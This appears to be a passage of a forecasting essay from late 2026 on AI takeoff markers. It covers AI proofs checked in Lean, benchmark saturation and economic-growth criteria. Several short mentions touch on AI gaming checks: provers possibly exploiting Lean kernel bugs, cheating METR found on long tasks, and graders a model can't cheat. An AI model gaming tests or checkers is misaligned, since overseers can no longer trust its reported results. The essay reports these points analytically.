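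A six-month experiment could largely settle the matter. Researchers would give a real research project to four versions of the same model: one that starts each day with no memory of earlier work, one that keeps as much history as fits in its context window, one that also writes notes, and one whose weights change as it works. New human employees would take on similar projects. Every month, the researchers would give the models and the employees new problems from their projects and ask outside experts to judge both the results and the choice of experiments.

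If the agent with notes kept improving at about the same rate as the people, changes to the weights would not be necessary. If it levelled off after a few weeks while the people and the agent with changing weights continued to improve, Patel's original argument would be right. Companies could get an earlier and much cheaper indication from their own records by checking whether people have to correct an agent less often as it spends longer on a project with the same underlying model.

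## Mathematics tests and how AI systems passed them

Many people chose mathematics as a marker partly because mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct, whereas experts can take months to judge whether an agent has learned a job. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so a system can work on it as fast as its computers allow. There is some record of how hard the problems are, because hundreds of contestants have attempted each Olympiad problem and experts have tried for a century to settle some conjectures. Unsolved problems also rule out the possibility that a model memorised the answers, as it may have done with an old exam.

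A problem listed as open may have been solved long ago. Thomas Bloom's website collects the more than a thousand problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, sometimes because someone had found or confirmed an old solution. Language models are also good at finding forgotten solutions, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Other problems may have stayed open because few people tried them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of unsolved problems that deals with this by asking mathematicians how significant each one is.

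### How Lean checks a proof

AI can write proofs faster than people can read them, so mathematicians increasingly rely on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

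The author first writes the theorem's statement in Lean, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a library that human experts review. Every step of the proof has to follow from a definition, an axiom or something already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if one fails, however convincing the argument looks.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. Lean accepts this version as a statement, but nobody could prove it, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

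A Lean expert would spot Buzzard's mistake at once, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

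Even running the check can be difficult. In September 2026 Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise, while Buzzard was still working on his own version (Xena's *FLT*, 2026). The code was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory checking it. He vouched for the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

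The kernel may also have bugs. AI found several in 2026, and some people worried that a system told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a new checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof.

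### The Olympiad and FrontierMath

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems over two days. In early 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been arguing about how fast takeoff would be, estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Each solved five problems and failed on the hardest, which Christiano had given AI only a 4% chance of solving.

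Yudkowsky had given the gold medal about twice the probability that Christiano had, so the outcome favours his view by a factor of about two. This is weak evidence about takeoff, and both men had thought gold unlikely. The contest soon stopped distinguishing between the best systems. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in an interview that basically every frontier model had won gold at the latest Olympiad.

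Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to last longer than earlier tests. Mathematicians wrote its problems, which are unpublished and have answers that a program can check. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, saw some of the first problems in 2024 and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a harder set of research-level problems, on which the best system then scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and Epoch declared it saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

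OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath, so its own models' scores on it call for some caution. Open problems avoid this concern because they have no known answers to leak. In early 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced a benchmark of unsolved problems, said AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved. AI had already solved several of Erdős' problems, though Epoch found it hard to say how much these mattered or how hard people had tried to solve them.

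### A counterexample to Erdős

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model produced the first AI result that many mathematicians considered important. It concerned how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a grid gives more. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a grid, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than he conjectured.

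Erdős's conjecture is about what happens as n keeps growing, so no single arrangement could have refuted it. The model had to find a method for producing ever larger arrangements and prove that they contain enough pairs, which takes much more than searching through examples until one works.

The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the result came from a routine evaluation of the model rather than a project to solve this problem. People had supplied the question. Erdős often stated his problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians then verified the proof. A later article in The Decoder says that human researchers adapted the proof's main technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture.

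### Hundreds of results in one day

OpenAI has given clearer figures for later results. On 1 August it released solutions to ten open mathematics problems, found by an early version of its model Astra. The tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000, according to the statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into papers.

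On 6 October the company released 372 more results. It said almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, at a very roughly estimated cost of $100 to $1,000. People contributed mainly by choosing the problems.

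The model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on about 9% of them. OpenAI classed 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried. This success rate is low for a benchmark, but each attempt costs so little that a company can afford to fail on most of them.

Some of the results were wrong or incomplete. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. None of the three withdrawn proofs came with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that did have Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader told that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily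 think that a computer had checked the whole thing.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' first responses. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite construction of his own in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems, and called the solutions deeply creative. His example suggests that part of the model's strength was applying known techniques where specialists had not thought to try them.

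### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula gives roughly how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count. It does so through the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros govern the error. In ordinary notation, the version in Mathlib says:

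if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on this formal statement more than a year before anyone proved it, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

Claude had failed at the problem a few months earlier. When an Anthropic staff member asked it to tackle the Riemann hypothesis, it instead found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic called an unintended byproduct. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

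On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account of the work. He says he started with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because an expert chose the problem and steered the work, the proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the October results are, although the theorem is far more famous.

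The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they understood why.

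Checking the proof took about a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the first results. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker written in Rust accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in just over three. The version of con-leche that came with Lean had neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it didn't support one of the proof's constructions, so Sutherland used a newer one.

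The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Number theorists and Lean experts had vetted the statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem the code proved was Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Claude's proof had passed a checker Claude had written, but it also passed checkers other people had written in several programming languages. The communities ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original could not run.

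Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), said that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the hypothesis to be proved in 2035. He also said that people had named this result in advance more often than any other in mathematics as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

### Counting the solved problems

A few famous results could give a misleading picture of mathematics as a whole. In December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025. The annual rate was 16 times the previous record of four in a year.

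AI doesn't seem to rely on counterexamples any more than people do, despite the suspicion that it is mainly good at finding them, which can be easier than proving that something always holds. Among the top 300 problems in the count, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

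Ranking by mentions favours problems that are old, have a memorable name or belong to fields that publish a lot. A conjecture may be mentioned often because many theorems assume it, as with the Riemann hypothesis, or because authors like to cite a famous question in their introductions. Neither reason shows how hard people have worked on it. A difficult problem that specialists describe in several ways could rank far too low. If one new idea settles several closely related problems, counting each of them would exaggerate the number of separate breakthroughs.

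These biases affect which problems are on the list, but they could explain the sudden increase only if AI were much better at famous problems than at others. It might be, since companies have good reason to work on problems that will make the news, and models are trained on more text about them. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) provides a useful check because it ranks problems differently, by having several language models compare them in pairs and judge which is more important. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 of these 500. Language models may also favor famous problems, so the two rankings are not fully independent, but both show a very large change.

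### What was still open

The most prominent problem still unsolved was P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026) described it as open on 3 December. AI had by then settled VP versus VNP, the algebraic version, which computer scientists had treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who seldom drinks, poured himself a glass of wine and wrote about the news.

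Aaronson felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". His fellow complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), saw no good approach and did not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". They broadly agreed about what AI had done by then, but disagreed about whether this problem needs a different kind of idea.

Thousands of less famous problems were also open, including about nine in ten of those OpenAI tried for its October release, but they may not all be useful as tests. Tao (2026) argued in September that people were using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent an unsolved problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most such problems are too easy or hopeless, and solving them would teach nobody anything. If Tao is right, open problems will eventually saturate as a marker, much as Olympiad problems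 did.

Forecasts of when AI would pass particular tests were mostly too late. Schmidt did better with his looser forecasts of graduate-level AI mathematicians by April 2026 and world-class ones by July. Epoch says that AI was solving problems designed for top human experts by the end of 2025, and the unit distance result came in May, so both forecasts were right if they were about solving hard problems. They are harder to defend if a mathematician must also choose good questions and explain the answers. Altman forecast "novel insights" in 2026. One reasonable test is whether experts use an AI's idea in their own new work, and by that standard his forecast came true within a week of the unit distance result.

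## What success in mathematics shows about takeoff

Of the three markers, mathematics is the one that AI has met most clearly. Outsiders can check the proofs, people had named several of the results in advance, and no one could solve a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis by luck. The link to takeoff is weaker. A theorem about prime numbers doesn't make the next model cheaper to train, so the proofs matter mainly as evidence of abilities that AI could also use in AI research.

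How much AI's proofs should change anyone's mind about takeoff depends on how likely those proofs would have been if takeoff were still far off. Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance of takeoff within a few years, and was sure that AI would master mathematics first if takeoff was near. If they thought AI had a 60% chance of mastering mathematics even with takeoff far off, the proofs should raise their estimate to only about 42%. If they put that chance at 20%, their estimate should rise to about 68%.

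AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in other fields. Dwarkesh Patel, introducing the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with a maker of mathematics videos, treats this lead as a preview of what will happen elsewhere. But the lead could also mean that mathematics suits AI unusually well.

### The argument from checkability

Paul Christiano, who once gave AI an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He gave two reasons for his change of view, METR's finding about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*).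 He thinks this would happen through the automation of AI research, which he expects to rapidly increase "the quality and quantity of labor" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

Ryan Greenblatt explains in more detail why skill at proofs might carry over. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview from August 2026, he describes practice tasks in which an AI trains a small model on eight chips. The goal might be to reach a given training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, as quickly as possible. A computer can score the attempt, so a company can use reinforcement learning, as it does for mathematics. The company then does the same with image models, video models and many other small projects, and hopes the skill transfers to full-sized projects.

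Greenblatt thinks AI research is in some ways easier to train on than mathematics. A mathematician often can't tell whether a failed proof was close to working, but a researcher trying to halve a model's training time can see when they are partway there. Improvements also tend to compound. If two changes each cut training time by 20% and don't interfere, together they cut it by 36%.

He expected the transfer to AI research to be "pretty good, but not amazing". He also expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, so one can accept the argument from checkability without accepting Christiano's timeline.

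Patel was the sceptic in that conversation, but by November he was arguing that the ability to solve well-defined problems matters even more in AI research than in mathematics. He writes that mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want a training method that works.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers Cindy Wu's objection that someone first has to define what "works" means. She thinks most of the job is turning vague goals into scores that a model can't cheat on. Patel points to a model's loss on text it has never seen, which is hard to fake. He adds that researchers designed the transformer for translation and the first reasoning models for school mathematics and simple coding, yet both turned out to be useful almost everywhere.

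His answer works best for early training, where loss is the actual target, and less well for later stages, when companies train models to do useful jobs. The cheating METR found on its longest tasks suggests Wu is right about how hard it is to write a reliable test.

### Original proofs and familiar ideas

The proofs refute the claim that language models can only repeat what they have seen, since nobody had proved these theorems before. But much of the work seems to combine known techniques. Patel describes it as finding connections between ideas from different fields. Greenblatt credits AI with "baby's first new theory" and says that nothing it has done compares with founding group theory, the mathematical study of symmetry. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord treats proof as one more part of mathematics to be automated, after more than a century of such automation. He sees very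 little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields.

Patel replies that AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. His example is the transformer, invented in 2017. Many researchers knew about attention, its core mechanism, before then. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier.

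As an example of a delayed discovery, Greenblatt thinks researchers could probably have trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, to reason at length about mathematics, with fairly interesting results. People had the idea, but making it work depended on choosing the right settings, avoiding bugs and having enough computing power. An AI that excelled at connecting ideas would have helped with the transformer, but it would also have needed good judgement about experiments to get a model to reason. Both examples benefit from hindsight, because people forget the equally plausible combinations that failed.

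### The brute-force objection

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, says the effort used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. Patel calculates that one person would have to think full-time for 4,000 years to match it. If all the recent results had taken this much effort, they might reflect OpenAI's budget more than its models' ability.

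Strictly speaking, a brute-force search tries possibilities until one works, and no computer could find a long proof that way. With ten options at each step, a 1,000-step proof has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and 130 billion is only about 10¹¹. The agents must have ruled out almost all the options without trying them, as a good mathematician does. Most of OpenAI's other results, including the October ones, needed far less effort.

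The objection is stronger if it is about how much human work came first. *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, relays an account by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He and Levent Alpöge had spent a year on Navier–Stokes with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had released Lean-checked proofs for related problems. Because they had put their drafts into Codex, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had learned from them. If it had, the 88-hour figure would leave out a year of work by two experts.

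Even expensive results could matter for takeoff, because companies would willingly spend as much on improving their own models. Naam argued that running many agents in parallel is much more useful for solving more problems than for solving harder ones. The Navier–Stokes result is evidence against this, but it is a single case, and the agents could check their work. Brown accepts that a team is less efficient than a single agent because no member has the whole context, and says there isn't yet good science on teams this large.

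### Slow experiments and ready-made questions

Being able to fail cheaply helped AI in mathematics at least as much as being able to check proofs with certainty. OpenAI got a result from about one in eleven of the problems it tried for its October release. If each attempt costs $500, a success costs about $5,500. Suppose an idea for training a model takes the same amount of thought and succeeds as often, but also needs a $100,000 test run. A success then costs about $1.1 million. The test run is also less reliable than checking a proof in Lean, because a lower loss could be luck, or the improvement could disappear in a larger model.

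Greenblatt's small practice projects reduce this cost if results from small models carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that some changes help large models much more than small ones, which suggests that results often don't carry over. An AI could become excellent at the practice projects and still miss the improvements that matter most. Greenblatt says that AI lacks "taste about in-the-weeds experiments", and he thinks this is a more serious gap than any lack of deep insight.

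Mathematics also had long lists of good questions, such as Erdős's problems. OpenAI's staff could choose problems for their models from questions that generations of experts had already judged worth asking. People also supplied some of the first ideas. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that AI has crossed a threshold, but notes that human researchers still set the agenda and provide the initial strategies.

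AI research has no comparable list. Patel would say it doesn't need one, because "lower the loss" is a single problem that researchers can keep making progress on for years. That is a fair reply for routine improvements, but researchers still have to choose among thousands of possible changes and can test only a few at full scale.

### Bessis on theorems and understanding

David Bessis, a former research mathematician, thinks that proving theorems was never the main point of mathematics. His motto in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) is the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding".

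His evidence comes from his own career. He considers one theorem in an unpublished paper his second-best result, although proving it took only a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra once the groundwork was in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it simple to state. He later used one of those definitions to settle a classical problem in his field, which made his reputation. He thinks writing the definitions was the better mathematics, but the profession mostly rewards proofs. AI could therefore take over the work that earns mathematicians their jobs while leaving the most valuable work nearly untouched.

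The Riemann hypothesis at first seemed to show that he was right, because AI had proved it in a form that nobody could read. Within a week, however, Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). VentureBeat reports that readable explanations were also starting to appear. AI did much of the work of shortening the proof to a length that people have a realistic chance of understanding, although they may not understand it yet.

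Bessis's argument is a good reason not to conclude that AI can replace mathematicians. It is a weaker argument against takeoff, because a company can use a better training method without understanding why it works. It would matter more if AI research came to depend on new concepts. Patel raised this possibility in August with the example of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Someone had to think to look for them, and their value took time to become clear. Greenblatt replied that anyone can explain scaling laws in a few minutes, and that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics. Patel wondered whether that would still be true once the easy ideas had run out.

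In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all of mathematics, but fears that human understanding could stall if universities don't adapt.

### Whether the gains came together

AI improved quickly at both mathematics and AI research over the same period. METR's assessment of Anthropic and the company's own automation index both point to rapid gains in AI research in 2026. Patel adds that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The wave of mathematical results began at about the same time.

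This is weaker support than it looks, because better models and more reinforcement learning would improve performance in both fields even if neither skill helped with the other. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, the kind that most resemble proofs. The acceleration at Anthropic had been under way for about seven months before the unit distance result, so success in mathematics was not an early sign of it.

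The evidence on choosing experiments is less favourable. Models seldom improved on researchers' good decisions in Anthropic's next-step test, and agents in the NeurIPS study struggled without a score to aim at. Greenblatt said in August that AI could match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but he didn't think this helped much. He also said its taste was improving. By then AI was solving open problems that had defeated specialists, so its judgement about experiments was well behind its skill at proofs.

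### Physics, cryptography and training code

The clearest successes outside mathematics have been in fields close to it. VentureBeat reports that in November the physicist Nathaniel Craig used GPT-6 Astra to work on defining the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a grid of points. Craig supplied the strategy and Astra led the detailed proof, parts of which Lean checked. Craig called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

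The same model helped another physicist, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, develop a proposed quantum theory of gravity, which other physicists were still disputing at the end of November. A computer can check whether such a theory follows from its assumptions, but not whether it describes nature correctly.

Mathematical ability transfers more easily to cryptography because many codes depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In early December, American security agencies and eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to codes designed to resist quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) links their statements to recent advances in cryptography and warns that AI will break things that people hadn't thought to list in advance.

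The results most relevant to takeoff are in the software that AI uses. Claude's gains on Anthropic's training-code test are the best public example. But a computer can score that task, so the gains could come from the same kind of training that produced the proofs, without any skill transferring between the two fields.

Researchers could test directly whether skill at proofs transfers to choosing experiments by comparing models with similar scores on a general capability index. They would give each model unpublished theorems to prove, then ask it to choose between experiments whose full-scale results the researchers already knew. If the models that were best at proofs also chose the best experiments, success in mathematics would be strong evidence that AI could soon run its own research. If the two skills were unrelated, AI would still have shown original, checkable reasoning at the highest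 level, but we could infer little from its success in mathematics about when takeoff might start.

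## Economic growth as a rival criterion

Some people think takeoff should be judged by AI's effect on the world rather than by its capabilities. On this view, a company's AI could prove famous theorems and speed up the company's research, but takeoff would start only when the world produced far more than before. The usual measure is output, the total value of goods and services produced, adjusted for inflation.

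### Christiano's doublings

Paul Christiano proposed the best-known growth criterion for takeoff in 2018. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years.

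His criterion measures how gradual a takeoff is, not whether one has begun. He expected AI powerful enough for perhaps 50% growth to arrive years before AI that could bring 100% growth. He also thought economic output was a good indicator of other large effects, such as military advantage.

A slow takeoff in this sense could still be startling. If the growth rate doubled every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%, output would more than double over the four years ending with the 48% year, so the takeoff would count as slow. If the rate quadrupled every year instead, from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%, output would grow by only 76% in the four years before the 192% year, and the takeoff would count as fast.

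AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looks for past cases in which the economy doubled in n years before it had completed a doubling over 4n years. It finds two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, the earlier of which coincides with the start of farming. Even the industrial revolution was slow by this standard. The ancient figures are sparse, but a fast takeoff would have no precedent in about five thousand years.

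Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, set a lower bar in February 2025. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Satya Nadella*), he called AI companies' claims to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." He had just mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries, so 10% is better read as a rough standard than a precise threshold. He expected the industries that use AI, not the technology companies, to benefit most.

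Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. Daniel Kokotajlo quotes this definition in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). AI could meet this definition before growth changed at all, because the software doesn't have to be in use yet.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Where the figure comes from |
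|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | Roughly the world economy in 2026 |
| 9% | 8 years | Christiano: should come before a two-year doubling |
| 10% | 7 years | Nadella's benchmark |
| 19% | 4 years | Christiano: should come before a one-year doubling |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Cotra's tenfold acceleration |
| 41% | 2 years | Christiano |
| 100% | 1 year | Christiano |

### What growth measures well and badly

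Government statisticians measure economic output, so judging AI by growth doesn't require trusting an AI company's account of its own progress. A company can train a model to do well on a benchmark, but it can make the world economy grow by 10% only by helping people produce far more of what they pay for.

Building a data centre for AI adds to GDP even if the AI turns out to be useless. A construction boom could therefore raise growth without a takeoff, but probably not to 10%. In a world economy of about $100 trillion, that would take about $7 trillion of spending in a single year on top of normal growth.

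AI can also improve enormously while output rises only a little. Suppose people at first spend half their money on things that AI makes cheaper and half on things it doesn't, and always buy the two in the same proportions. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If a better AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, the same income buys twice as much. The better AI cuts costs a thousand times further, but output is only 10% higher because, as in Amdahl's law, the half that AI doesn't make cheaper limits the total gain.

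### Why laboratories and the economy could come apart

Even very capable AI takes time to spread, because organisations have to change how they work. Nadella told Patel that this would be "a real challenge". His example was forecasting at a multinational company before PCs, email and spreadsheets. People sent faxes around, somebody turned them into a memo, and people wrote in their numbers. A company that used computers only to send the faxes faster would have missed most of the benefit.

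Laws can also slow AI's effect on the economy. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* discusses the view that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. The world could then have very powerful AI without most people getting much richer.

Growth may also start late and then rise suddenly. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on GDP until it was close to transformative. Suppose AI produces a thousandth of world output, and its output triples every year while the rest grows by 3%. With both rates constant, world growth is still below 5% in the third year, but it reaches 16% in the fifth and 129% in the eighth. If AI also needs more of everything else to be useful, growth could stay low for longer.

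The length of a takeoff also depends on whether it is measured across the whole economy or within AI research. AI companies will probably automate their own research before other companies automate their offices. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's mental work, it may already do most AI research. A takeoff measured from that point will be much shorter than one measured from when AI can do a fifth of AI research.

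### Output and productivity in late 2026

World growth in 2026 was far below all of these thresholds. In October, the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for the year, down from 3.5% in 2025, and 3.4% for 2027 (reported in Yicai by Hou, 2026). The IMF thought investment in AI was increasing demand, partly offsetting the effects of conflict in the Middle East, but that it was not yet clear whether AI would raise productivity.

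US output grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, nearly twice the previous quarter's pace (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Officials had first estimated 3.4%, and they raised the figure partly because of AI construction and software investment. But an annualised rate is what growth would be if one quarter's pace lasted all year, and it often doesn't. Growth had also reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025, then fell to 0.2% by the end of that year. The IMF expected US growth of 2.3% for 2026 as a whole.

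Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) reports that AI investment contributed less to American output than the spending suggests, because much of it went on imports. Some of that spending counts toward other countries' output instead. The IMF expected South Korea, which makes many of the world's memory chips, to grow by 3.3%. World output is a better measure than American output partly because it also includes what those countries produce.

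Productivity, or output per hour worked, would be a clearer sign of takeoff. People can't increase their working hours by 19% a year, so nearly all the extra growth would have to come from producing more per hour. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that American productivity outside farming rose at an annualised 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the whole year it rose 2.4%, barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947.

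Two other figures in the release look more like the start of a takeoff. Productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% in a year, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A takeoff would probably push both in these directions, as AI did work that companies used to pay people for. But those corporations' profits per unit of output rose 18.7% over the same year, which can happen for many reasons. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly. One year of fast productivity growth in one part of the economy is weak evidence of a takeoff, although several in a row would be hard to dismiss.

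### Revenue and the price of chips

AI companies' revenue should respond sooner than GDP, because customers start paying for AI long before it changes the whole economy. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of the leading companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year.

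The apparent acceleration in combined revenue may only reflect a change in which company was largest. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with ten times Anthropic's revenue, and OpenAI keeps growing 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. In a takeoff, growth would keep accelerating after Anthropic made up most of the total.

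Todd also watches the price of renting AI chips. He estimates that if chips could do white-collar work, their rental price could rise from about $2 an hour towards $50, a typical American white-collar wage. Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. The rise is consistent with a takeoff, but prices are still far below $50, and a temporary rush to buy coding agents would also push them up.

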